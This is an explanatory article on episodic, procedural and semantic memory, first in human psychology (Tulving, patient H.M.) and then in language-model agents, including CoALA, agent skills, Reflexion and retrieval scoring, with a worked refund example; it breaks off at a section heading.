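# Episodic and Procedural Memory in Language-Model Agents, and Lifelong Learning Across Task Sequences

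## What are episodic memory, procedural memory and lifelong learning?

Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, such as last summer's flat tyre. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. Psychologists and neuroscientists developed both terms to describe human memory in the second half of the twentieth century. Engineers now also use them for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step using software tools. An agent can keep records of its past tasks (episodic memory) or general methods drawn from them (procedural memory), and either may help with later tasks. Lifelong learning means improving over a long series of tasks without getting worse at the earlier ones.

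### Memory for events and memory for facts

In March 1971 the psychologist Endel Tulving attended a conference in Pittsburgh on organisation in memory. Three papers on how people understand language used a new term, "semantic memory", from M. Ross Quillian's doctoral dissertation. As Tulving recalled in 1987, the speakers did not seem to be talking about the memory that psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885. Psychologists typically gave people a list of words and later asked which words had been on it. This tested memory for an event, since people already knew the words themselves. Tulving described the difference in a chapter published in 1972. He called the kind of memory psychologists had long studied "episodic memory", adapting the phrase "nonepisodic memory" from S. Munsat's book on the concept of memory.

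By the chapter's definition, quoted in Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, episodic memory "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations of time and place among them. Tulving first described semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus", a person's organised knowledge of words, their meanings and the rules for using them, and later widened it to include knowledge of the world in general. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic memory, while remembering the lesson in which one learned it is episodic memory. On Tulving's account, semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were acquired, and it allows inference and generalisation. An episodic memory always refers to the person's own past, and Tulving thought it was more easily lost than semantic memory.

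Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory tentatively in 1972, calling it "pre-theoretical". In a 1983 book he committed to two systems that can work independently, though he held that they interact almost all the time. The 1972 chapter described episodic memory as a more or less faithful record of experience, but the 1983 book allowed that much remembering is inaccurate. Many psychologists now think that people store something closer to the gist of an episode and rebuild the rest when they recall it.

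### Knowing how

People can state facts and describe events, but much of what they know can't be stated in this way. *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes* recounts that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this difference in 1949 as one between "knowing that" and "knowing how". The first evidence that the brain keeps these two kinds of knowledge separate came from a single patient.

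In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., to try to control his epilepsy. H.M.'s major convulsions fell from more than fifty a year to one every two or three years, but he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his state fourteen years after the operation. His intelligence was unharmed. In 1962 he scored 118 on a standard intelligence test, up from 104 shortly before surgery, but he scored 64 on a memory scale, which is grossly abnormal. He once remarked that "every day is alone in itself," and after six months in a job that included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not describe the work or the place.

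*The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes a mirror-drawing task that Brenda Milner gave H.M. seven years after his operation. He had to trace the outline of a five-pointed star with a pencil while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. Without practice, people tend to move their hand the wrong way. H.M. learned the skill within ten trials and retained it over three days, but at the end he did not remember ever having done the task.

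His results on mazes were very different. Milner and her colleagues gave him a maze with 28 choice points, which comparable people master in fewer than 25 trials, and he showed no improvement in 215. They then covered most of the board, leaving a path short enough to hold in mind at once. He learned this path after 155 trials and relearned it faster on later days, even after a six-day gap. But when they uncovered a little more of the maze, the practice didn't detectably help him.

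For a time, researchers treated motor skills as an exception to the general memory loss in amnesia. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire changed that in 1980, when they found that amnesic patients could also learn to read mirror-reversed text, a perceptual skill rather than a motor one. They proposed two broad classes of knowledge. Declarative memory covers facts and events, so it includes both of Tulving's kinds. Procedural memory covers skills, which build up with practice even though learners can report little of what they are learning. Researchers later added a wider term, nondeclarative memory, for every kind of memory that survives in amnesic patients, including simple conditioning. Most now use "procedural" only for skills and habits.

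*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the textbook account of H.M. It points out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, and that he understood and used them. He needed to know what to trace before he could get better at tracing it. The main finding still stands, since he improved without remembering the practice, but the objection counts against treating a whole skilled performance as purely procedural memory. Most things that people do well probably draw on both procedural memory and knowledge of facts.

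The systems differ in how fast they learn and in whether people can describe what they have learned. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, a declarative memory can form after one exposure, whereas nondeclarative learning is slow and shows only as a change in behaviour. People can recollect an event and describe it, but they express a habit by carrying it out.

Unlike an episodic memory, a procedure is not tied to one time and place, so people can ride a bicycle without recalling a single lesson. But a procedure can depend heavily on the form of the task. *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) cites an experiment in which severely amnesic patients slowly learned a task by trial and error, though they could not say at the start of a session what the task was. Their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed its format. Declarative knowledge is more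 flexible and can guide behaviour in situations quite unlike the one where the person learned it.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why a brain would need both a fast learner and a slow one. The hippocampus, which lies in the region that Scoville operated on, records each new experience quickly and gives even similar experiences distinct patterns of activity, so that they do not interfere. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and uses overlapping patterns, so it comes to represent what many experiences share. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* explains that during sleep and other idle periods, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, mixed together, and each replay alters the neocortex a little. This division differs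 from the one between declarative and procedural memory, since the neocortex in this theory gathers general knowledge of every sort, including facts. The division also seems less sharp than the theory suggests, because people can learn regularities across events within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reviews signs that the hippocampus takes part in that as well.

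### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are numbers, usually many billions, that training sets and that determine the model's output for a given input. They do not change in ordinary use. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. The instructions, the request, and whatever has happened so far in the current task must all fit within it. Tools let the model's output have effects, such as running a command or searching the web.

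The harness is the ordinary software that joins these parts. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The harness gives the model the bug report, and the model outputs a command to list the project's files. The harness runs the command, adds the list to the input and calls the model again. The model then outputs a command to open one of the files. This continues until the model outputs a fix and a message that the task is finished.

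Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the same loop, with a memory added, as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first line, π stands for the model. At step t it produces an action aₜ from the current input xₜ, whatever the reading operation R fetches from the memory Mₜ, and the goals gₜ. In the second line, an updating operation U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any signal of success rₜ, and produces the memory for the next step. U may summarise, correct or delete entries as well as add them. Because the agent's actions determine what goes into memory and the memory shapes later actions, one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

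Nothing in this loop preserves M after the task ends. In the simplest harness, M is just the text in the context window, which the harness discards when the task is done. The weights don't change either, so the agent starts its hundredth task exactly where it started its first. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week. Without stored memory, it has to relearn the directory structure in each session, and on Monday it may retry the same fix that crashed the build on Friday. Unlike H.M., who at least got better at mirror drawing, an agent with nothing stored gains neither the recollection nor the skill. To carry anything over, someone must either train the weights further or have the harness save text, code or data outside the model and read it back in later.

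What there is to save is, in the first place, the trajectory: the full record of one attempt at a task. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, define a task by an environment, a first observation and a goal. The environment might be a shopping website, the first observation its home page, and the goal to buy a laptop for under $1,000. A trajectory is then the series

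ξ = ⟨o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …⟩

in which o is what the agent observed at each step, a is what it did, and r is the feedback it got, which may be a number or a remark in words. In some tasks useful feedback arrives only at the end, so that the record shows that an attempt failed without showing where. Two attempts at the same task can give quite different trajectories, since both the model's output and the website may vary.

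A task sequence is an ordered series of tasks that one agent attempts without a memory reset between them. The tasks may all come from one environment, such as buying different products on one website, or from several, such as buying a product on a shopping site and then booking a trip on a travel site.

### Learning without losing

Lifelong learning, which many authors call continual or incremental learning, is a system's ability to take in new knowledge over time, combine it with what it has, and retain the old. Zheng and his co-authors put the aim in a formula. If J(T⁽ⁱ⁾, π) is the reward that an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) can expect on task i, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

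J(T⁽¹⁾, π) + J(T⁽²⁾, π) + … + J(T⁽ⁿ⁾, π).

The formula has no term for task order or improvement, so a strong agent that learned nothing along the way could still reach a high total. Finding out whether an agent has learned requires comparing its performance with and without its experience.

The oldest obstacle to lifelong learning is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers identified in the 1980s and 1990s. A neural network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before, because it stores many items in the same weights. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise spoken words from a large body of speech, through many small adjustments. If the network is then trained on one new word alone, the weights shift quickly to fit that word, and recognition of other words that rely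 on the same weights gets worse. The old words are no longer in the training data, so they produce no errors that would correct the shift. Mixing old examples in with the new ones restores that correction, much as replay does in the theory of complementary learning systems.

Freezing a network's weights would prevent forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing new. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old knowledge (stability) and being able to learn new things (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. Some networks also lose plasticity on their own, becoming worse at learning new tasks as training goes on. Zheng and colleagues list this loss of plasticity as the field's second main problem, alongside catastrophic forgetting.

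The standard remedies for forgetting date from before 2025 and apply to a model's weights. Some replay stored examples from earlier tasks. Others, such as Elastic Weight Consolidation, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for those tasks, and a third group adds capacity to the network for each new task. From about 2020 researchers applied such ideas to language models, for instance when training them further on newer text, and from about 2023 they turned to agents. An agent can keep its experience in files outside the model, where a new note need not overwrite an old one. But its harness still has to find the right note among a growing number, and the model has to act on it.

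## What do the two kinds of memory correspond to in a language-model agent?

Psychologists defined episodic and procedural memory by what people can recall and do. Researchers who apply the terms to agents differ on which parts of the software they refer to. Most use "episodic memory" for a store of past trajectories or summaries of them. Researchers have used "procedural memory" for the model's weights, the agent's code, and text that the agent reads when a task requires it.

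### The CoALA framework

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed the CoALA framework in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* to give agent designers a common vocabulary, and much of the later work starts from it. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls it the standard reference on how to organise an agent's memory. CoALA's four kinds of memory come from older AI programs, especially Soar, which researchers developed in the 1980s to imitate human problem-solving.

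Soar runs on rules called productions, which pair a condition with an action. In a 1972 example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. In each cycle, Soar compares its rules with its working memory, which holds its current perceptions and goals, and carries out the action that fits best. The rules are its procedural memory. Its semantic memory holds facts about the world, and its episodic memory holds sequences of its own past behaviour.

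Sumers and colleagues compared a language model to a huge set of such rules. Given a text X, the model assigns a probability P(Yᵢ | X) to each possible continuation Yᵢ, as though it had a rule "X may become X Yᵢ" for each continuation and picked a rule at random according to those probabilities. By this comparison, the weights are procedural memory because they set the probabilities and so determine what the agent does next, as Soar's rules do.

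CoALA also counts the agent's own code as procedural memory. Some of this code carries out actions, such as searching a store of notes, and the rest determines which action comes next. Sumers and colleagues call the knowledge in the weights "implicit" and the knowledge in the code "explicit". Episodic memory in CoALA holds earlier experience, such as records of past games. Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself, drawn from sources like Wikipedia or from the agent's own conclusions. Working memory holds whatever the current step needs, and the harness builds each model input from it.

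They illustrate the scheme with a shopping assistant. Its semantic memory lists the items for sale, its episodic memory records each customer's purchases and conversations, and its procedural memory contains the functions that search the other two. They would let the assistant write only to episodic memory. The assistant shouldn't change the inventory, and they consider changes to procedural memory much riskier than changes to the other two, because a bad change can introduce bugs or let the agent act against its designers' intentions.

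Even in 2023, some agents wrote their own procedures. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, wrote short programs such as "combatZombie", saved the ones that worked, and searched this library when it met a new task. The agent in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) also stored its procedural memory in code and model parameters, but only further training could change that memory.

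### From code to text

Since 2025 many authors have used "procedural memory" mainly for written instructions. The best-known format is the skill. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* presented skills as a way for people to capture and share their "procedural knowledge". A skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, and any other files it needs. When the agent starts, the harness puts only the name and description of each skill into the model's input. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the model opens the main file and can then open the others. A skill can hold procedures as both text and code. For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF forms includes a short program that lists the fields in a form, which the agent can run without reading it.

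A skill is structured roughly like a Soar rule, with the description as its condition and the instructions as its action. Soar checks every rule's condition in each cycle, whereas an agent with skills relies on the model to recognise from a line or two of description that a skill applies, and then to follow the instructions.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for the move to text: a model without a written skill has to work out a procedure from its weights every time. People can also read and correct a text file, which they can't do with weights. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) reserves the procedural label for skills and calls the weights "static semantic memory", whereas CoALA counts them as procedural. *TalentRL* (2026) also keeps the weights in procedural memory, alongside natural language, executable code and continuous representations, which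 are strings of numbers that no one can read as words.

### One refund in five forms

In an invented example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. On 3 March a customer called Ana returns a £40 kettle. The agent submits a £40 refund to her bank card, but the payment system rejects it. The agent tries again and gets the same error. It then looks up how Ana paid, finds that £25 came from the card and £15 from a gift voucher, and successfully refunds each amount to its source.

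The harness could save this as an episode, a dated record with the order number, the two rejected requests, the lookup and the two refunds that worked. If Ana writes a week later to ask why only £25 has reached her bank, the agent will find the answer there. The agent could also imitate the successful steps when another customer has paid in two ways. A full record leaves out very little, but it is long, it includes the mistakes, and the agent has to work out each time which step solved the problem.

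An agent could also store the same event as a fact: "The payment system rejects a card refund larger than the amount charged to that card." It can use this sentence outside refund requests, for instance to warn a customer at checkout that a refund would arrive in two parts. The sentence leaves out Ana, the date and the remedy. If the shop changes its payment system in June, the agent can't tell from the sentence that it was written before the change.

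Written as a text procedure, the event might become: "Look up how the customer paid. Refund each payment method separately, up to the amount charged to it. Check that every refund has gone through before replying." A model can adapt this to an order paid in three ways, or to a customer who returns one item and keeps two. But the procedure leaves out the error message that explained the lookup, so a later agent can't tell whether that step is essential. The agent also has to find the text and follow it.

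In code, the procedure could be a function of three lines:

```
def refund_order(order):
    for payment in payments(order):
        refund(payment.method, payment.amount)
```

One call now does the lookup and all the refunds the same way every time, and the model doesn't have to keep track of the steps. But this leaves no room for judgement. The function always refunds the whole order, so a customer who returns one item out of three gets too much money back.

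Finally, someone could train the model on the record, most likely together with many similar ones, since a single refund would rarely change its behaviour reliably. The model would then tend to look up the payment before issuing any refund, without searching for or reading a stored record. Nobody could inspect this tendency or see when it arose, and removing it would require more training or restoring the old weights. The training might also affect how the model does other tasks. The agent probably could not recall the details of Ana's order well enough to answer her.

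A shop can use more than one of these. Du describes a returns agent that combines scripts for processing returns, a general rule about which damaged items qualify for express replacement, and the details of the current case. Du says most current systems handle only two of CoALA's four kinds of memory well.

### Is a written procedure procedural?

In the human sense, the refund instructions look more like declarative memory. A skill file is more like the spoken instructions H.M. received for mirror drawing than the skill he gained by practice. An agent can quote the file, and someone can write it after one success and rewrite it a minute later, none of which is possible with a skill like riding a bicycle.

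Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five properties of episodic memory in people and animals: it lasts, its owner can reason about it explicitly, it forms after a single exposure, it concerns one particular occasion, and it includes the context, such as when and why the event happened. They also mark which of these properties the other kinds of memory share. The last row below adds the refund instructions to their comparison.

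| | Lasts | Open to explicit reasoning | Forms after one exposure | Concerns one occasion | Includes context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic memory | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procedural memory | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Written refund instructions | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The instructions match semantic memory on four properties and procedural memory on three. Practice alone also doesn't change how the agent uses them, which the table leaves out. A cook who makes the same dish every week eventually stops looking at the recipe, but an agent reads its refund instructions on the hundredth task just as it did on the first, unless someone also trains the model.

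This distinction matters in practice because models don't always do what they read. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a project with steps to carry out on request, each only once unless the user ordered a repeat. They kept the rules and the model the same and varied how the record of finished steps reached the agent. With only the conversation as a record, the model Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist, shown at every turn, raised this to 55%. The figure was 84% when the software also stated what the record implied for the current request, and 98% when the software blocked any action that broke the rules. In one case, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it.

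These records describe a task's status, not how to do it, so they are only indirect evidence about written procedures. The gaps also shrank when the model reasoned at length before each reply. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have correct information in its input and fail to act on it, and a written procedure helps only if the model acts on it. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue from the same gap that text is a poor way to store procedures and that agents should store them as adjustments to the model's internal activity. Their results only partly support this. Written workflows scored higher on average than the adjustments on all three models they tested, though the two together did best.

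On the other side, people who call skills procedural memory point to what skills do. *SoK* (2026) compares them to the condition–action rules of ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, and to the way human experts come to treat a series of steps as a single unit. The best evidence for this view comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They ran agents on the same tasks, mostly command-line work, with and without skills, and classified how the skill had made a difference. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the skill kept the agent to a reliable series of setup steps, tool calls and checks, while it supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%.

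Those percentages come from people reading a sample of trajectories. They would probably differ in a business with many private rules, such as the shop's policy on vouchers, which no model could know from its training. They do show that written skills mostly affect how an agent proceeds, as a procedure should. But the model still has to find the right skill. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success still held steady, partly because related skills could also help.

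A written procedure is therefore declarative in how an agent takes it in and procedural in its effect on what the agent does. The distinction matters to designers because written procedures and trained tendencies fail in different ways. An agent may overlook, misread or ignore written instructions, while a trained tendency doesn't need to be found or read but is hard to correct. Code falls in between because it runs without the model interpreting it, but in most agents the model still has to call it.

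### One system under several labels

Reflexion, an agent from 2023, writes comments on its own failed attempts and reads them before it tries again. Sumers and colleagues classify these comments as semantic memory, for example "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". *Procedural Graphs* (2026) classifies Reflexion as episodic memory because the comments come from past trajectories. *TalentRL* classifies it as procedural memory because the comments affect how the agent acts. Each choice is defensible, since a comment can be classified by its content, its origin or its use.

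In other cases, calling a memory "procedural" adds little. *Memp* (2025) builds what it calls procedural memory from written guidelines or from whole past trajectories, but a whole trajectory is also the clearest example of an episode. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes systems with a separate module for each kind of memory. The episodic module might store an event with a summary and a time, while the procedural module might store a list of steps in a structured text format. A manager directs each query to a module, which finds entries by similarity of meaning or by matching words. Apart from the format, the procedural module in such a system can work exactly like the others.

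*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* similarly criticizes CoALA for naming semantic and episodic memory separately without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. A fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory of one remark by a user can fade unless it turns into something lasting. In the shop, the rule about card refunds should last as long as the payment system does, while the details of Ana's kettle will matter for a few months at most. If a harness applies the same rules to both entries, their different names don't affect how it updates or forgets them.

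*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) largely sets the psychological terms aside. It sorts memory by form (text and other readable units, weights, or internal activity) and separately by function. "Factual" memory records knowledge about users and the world, "experiential" memory helps the agent solve problems better, and "working" memory serves the current task. This avoids much of the confusion, but experiential memory covers both a record of Ana's refund and the steps drawn from it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reports a finer division of experiential memory into raw cases, strategies such as workflows, and executable skills.

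*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) cites another proposal, in which episodes, skills and rules are increasingly compressed forms of the same experience. Skills do tend to be shorter than the trajectories they come from, but a shorter entry isn't necessarily more general. "Ana's refund failed twice on 3 March, then worked" is shorter than the three-step refund procedure, and it doesn't help with the next refund.

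### Which memory do agents lack?

Three position papers disagree about what agents most need, largely because they put procedural memory in different places. Pink and colleagues think episodic memory is the missing part. They imagine an agent that helps develop Linux, an operating system with over 40 million lines of code and decades of past decisions. The agent would need to know when and why people made particular changes. Current methods each supply only some of the five properties of episodic memory. Material in the context window lacks only one, because it doesn't last. Text in an ordinary searchable store lasts, but usually without a record of when and why it was stored. What a model learns in training also lasts, but training can't capture a single occasion after one exposure.

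Pink and colleagues propose combining the context window, an external store and the model's weights. The agent would move events from its context window into the store and fetch them when they were relevant, and periodic training would turn the stored episodes into general knowledge and skills in the weights. Procedures would then end up in the weights, much as the neocortex gathers general knowledge in the theory of complementary learning systems. Pink and colleagues argue that a large context window could not replace this system, because designers would need to know in advance how far back an agent might have to look, and because very long inputs either take too much computation or force the system to discard details. This is a good argument for an external store. Their case for training the episodes into the weights is weaker, because they list training without loss of older knowledge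 as an unsolved problem, and a written procedure can generalise from episodes without training.

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, argue that a language model is procedural memory and little else. Training adjusts its weights through repetition, as practice strengthens a pianist's habits, and makes it fluent but inflexible. They expect this to work in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "kind" environments, which have stable rules and clear feedback, like chess, and to fail in "wicked" ones, where the rules shift and feedback is ambiguous. Their main example is customer engagement, which is their employer's business. A customer who leaves a chat midway may be annoyed, distracted or undecided, and a model that starts every conversation afresh has no way to determine which. They would add a separate learning program that tracks what works for each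 customer and passes its conclusions to the model, which only writes the reply.

The paper's recommendation is sensible, but the comparison with habit doesn't support it. A model's weights also hold many facts that the model can state and reason about, so they aren't purely procedural. Models forget between conversations because their weights stay fixed in ordinary use, not because of any general property of procedural memory. A pianist's habits, for example, keep changing with practice. Some of the limits described in the paper are also out of date. It states that models can't properly infer that whales breathe air from the premises that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals, but current models do this easily.

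Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that agents lack procedural memory. They accept that models absorb many procedures in training, but by procedural memory they mean procedures that people and programs can inspect and change. They favour a goal graph, in which each goal links to the goals that must be met first. In Minecraft, a diamond axe requires diamonds, diamonds require an iron pickaxe, and the pickaxe requires iron. For a new task, the harness finds the relevant part of the graph, turns it into text and adds it to the model's input. In a stricter version, the harness also rejects any action attempted before its prerequisites are met.

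In tests on 66 Minecraft tasks, with 30 runs of each, Llama 3.2-Vision with goal graphs succeeded in 72.3% of runs on tasks that needed gold and 66.1% on those that needed diamond. No other method in the comparison exceeded 7.5% on the gold tasks or 11.5% on the diamond tasks. With Gemma 3, the diamond figure was only 31.7%. These are large gains, but Minecraft's recipes are unusually strict and well documented, and the paper acknowledges that it has no results from any other field. In the basic version, the model also receives the graph as text, so the doubts about written instructions apply here too. For example, the model may wrongly treat a goal as finished and continue from there.

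A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, and the graph doesn't change when the agent succeeds or fails. This matters for lifelong learning because an agent can have extensive procedural memory without learning anything from its own experience.

### Telling the kinds apart by what they do

Because the labels vary so much, it is safest to classify a stored item by how it is used in a later task. It works as episodic memory if the task depends on details of a particular event, such as who was involved, when it happened and how it ended. It works as procedural memory if it guides the choice or order of actions in a new case, and would do so equally well if the events it came from were unknown. It works as semantic memory if it is a statement that the agent can use for many purposes and that doesn't specify any steps.

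A simple way to tell the two kinds of memory apart is to delete the names, dates and outcomes. The agent can then no longer answer Ana's question from the record of her refund, but the written refund steps are as useful as before. The steps are procedural whether they are stored as text, code or weights, though the format affects how much the model has to find, interpret and follow. Leung and colleagues also classify memory by function. They call workflows drawn from past trajectories "boundary cases", but count them as procedural because they encode how to do something.

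Some items can be either kind of memory, depending on how the agent uses them. If the agent consults Ana's record to answer Ana, the record is episodic memory. If it copies the successful steps for another customer, the same record serves as a procedure, even though no one has rewritten it. This may be why *Always-On Agents* (2026) includes stored trajectories among procedural skills. An agent can also derive a procedure from a fact. If it reads that card refunds can't exceed the card charge, it may work out that it should look up the payment first.

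Some items contain several kinds of memory. A skill folder for refunds might include the steps, the shop's voucher policy, a program that sends the money, and a note about the day a refund went wrong. It makes more sense to classify the parts than the folder. The criterion is hardest to apply to weights, because there is no separate item to examine. A trained model that looks up the payment before every refund may have acquired a habit, or it may have learned the rule about card refunds and be working out the step each time. Its behaviour in ordinary cases would be the same either way.

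## How does an agent store and reuse single past episodes?

To reuse an episode, the harness has to write a record of it, index the record, retrieve it when it seems relevant to a later task, and insert it into the model's input. Information can be lost at each stage, and methods differ mainly in where they allow this loss.

### Write, index, retrieve, insert

In the refund example, the harness could log each request and error message as it occurred, without filtering for importance. It could also wait until Ana had her money and then store the whole trajectory, or a model's summary of it. The outcome is available by then, so the harness can, for instance, keep only successes. The *Dreams* page of Anthropic's developer documentation describes a mixture of the two, in which agents write to a memory store as they work and a separate job can later reread that store together with transcripts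 of past sessions.

Most systems index records by their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The designer must also choose how much text each embedding covers. As Du explains, indexing single tool calls makes an exact error message easy to find but breaks a repair of several steps into fragments. Indexing whole sessions keeps the repair together and buries the error message.

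The harness retrieves a record by embedding a query and taking the closest entries. The user's own words often make a poor query. In Du's example, "Why did that crash?" has little in common with the crash log from two sessions earlier that would answer it. The harness can have the model rewrite the question, send several versions and merge the results, or add the agent's current subgoal to the query.

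Finally, the harness pastes the retrieved text into the model's input. The model processes its whole input again at every step, so a 4,000-token trajectory that stays there for all 25 steps of a task adds 100,000 input tokens in total.

### Recency, importance and relevance

An early and influential version of this cycle comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small town. The harness wrote one sentence for each thing a character observed, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", with the time of writing and the time of last retrieval. The model also rated each record's importance from 1 to 10 when the harness wrote it. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone on a date got 8. To choose what a character should recall, the harness computed for every record

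score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance.

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the last retrieval. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The harness rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights α are 1, and the harness adds the highest-scoring records that fit in the context window to the input.

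Suppose the shop's agent used this score a week after Ana's refund, when a customer returns a coat that he bought partly with a gift voucher. Its memory holds three records, with invented values for importance and relevance:

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes refunded to one card | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.75 = 1.75 |
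| Customer threatened to sue over a lost parcel | 48 | 0.786 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.63 + 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.63 |
| Ana's refund, split between card and voucher | 168 | 0.431 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 0.57 + 1.00 = 1.57 |

Ana's record ranks last, although it is the only one that would help. Rescaling exaggerates the differences when there are only three records, but ranking a useful record too low is a real weakness. Favoring recent records makes sense in a simulated town, where a character's morning should affect its afternoon. But a way of handling refunds doesn't become less useful because nobody needed it for a week.

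This memory stores single observations with their times, but doesn't explicitly record which action led to which result. Each record needs one short rating, and the designer can cap the number of tokens the memory inserts. The score was used with the models of 2023, and most retrieval-based memories still use it, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Newer methods for agents that carry out tasks either replace the score's fixed terms with evidence of what has helped before or let the agent do the search itself.

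### Self-criticism after a failure

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded. The evaluator can be a test, a simple rule or another call to a model. After a failure, the agent writes a comment identifying the mistaken action and what to do instead. The harness keeps only the last one to three comments, so it can insert them all into the prompt without an index.

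One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. The agent with self-criticism solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that started again without it stopped improving after six or seven. In failed attempts, agents commonly acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up, and self-criticism eliminated almost all of these errors. On questions about Wikipedia articles, an agent with self-criticism scored 8 percentage points higher than one that only kept its latest trajectory in the input.

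A comment of a few sentences uses far fewer tokens than a trajectory, but it omits the individual steps and may attribute a failure to the wrong one. Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the same task each time, so its stored comments were always about the task it was attempting. Their results don't show whether a comment on one task helps with another. Later systems, including MemRL, keep such comments in a searchable store and retrieve them for other tasks too.

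### Whole trajectories as examples

Language models often do better at a task after reading a solved example. *Synapse* (2023) applied this to agents that operate a computer. Its harness embeds the description and starting state of a new task, finds similar past tasks, and puts their trajectories into the input as examples.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) let the agent collect its own examples. The harness stored every successful trajectory and discarded the failed ones, because they don't show which steps were bad. It searched the store again at each step, using the goal, the plan and the agent's latest reasoning as the query. Success on test tasks rose from 73% to 89% in ALFWorld and from 75% to 79% on database queries. Results varied noticeably between runs, because the first few stored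 trajectories influenced which later ones succeeded.

Gains can be larger when tasks share many steps. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, used AppWorld, where an agent runs errands through nine simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. One trajectory from the most similar training task raised success by 29 points over no example and 16 points over a fixed, handwritten one. Each additional trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task. When several fit in the context window, choosing a set that covered the different parts of the task worked better than choosing the closest matches individually.

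Gupta and colleagues also tested a form of reuse that takes less computation. At each step, the harness compares the agent's latest thought with the thoughts in stored trajectories and adds a short matching excerpt to the end of the input for that step only. The excerpts improved performance with almost no extra computation, and using them together with trajectories worked best.

Software work is a harder case because a single stored trajectory can be 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal et al., 2026) gave agents 99 bugs to fix, each with one past trajectory that the benchmark labels as related. With the full trajectory available, the agent fixed 24 bugs, compared with 23 without memory. The average number of turns fell from 70 to 50, but token use per task rose from 452,000 to 768,000, even with repeated input tokens counted at a tenth of their number. This was a single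 run, but it suggests that finding the right episode isn't enough. AppWorld tasks reuse the same few apps, whereas two related bugs may share little beyond the part of the code where they occur.

### When a similar episode does not help

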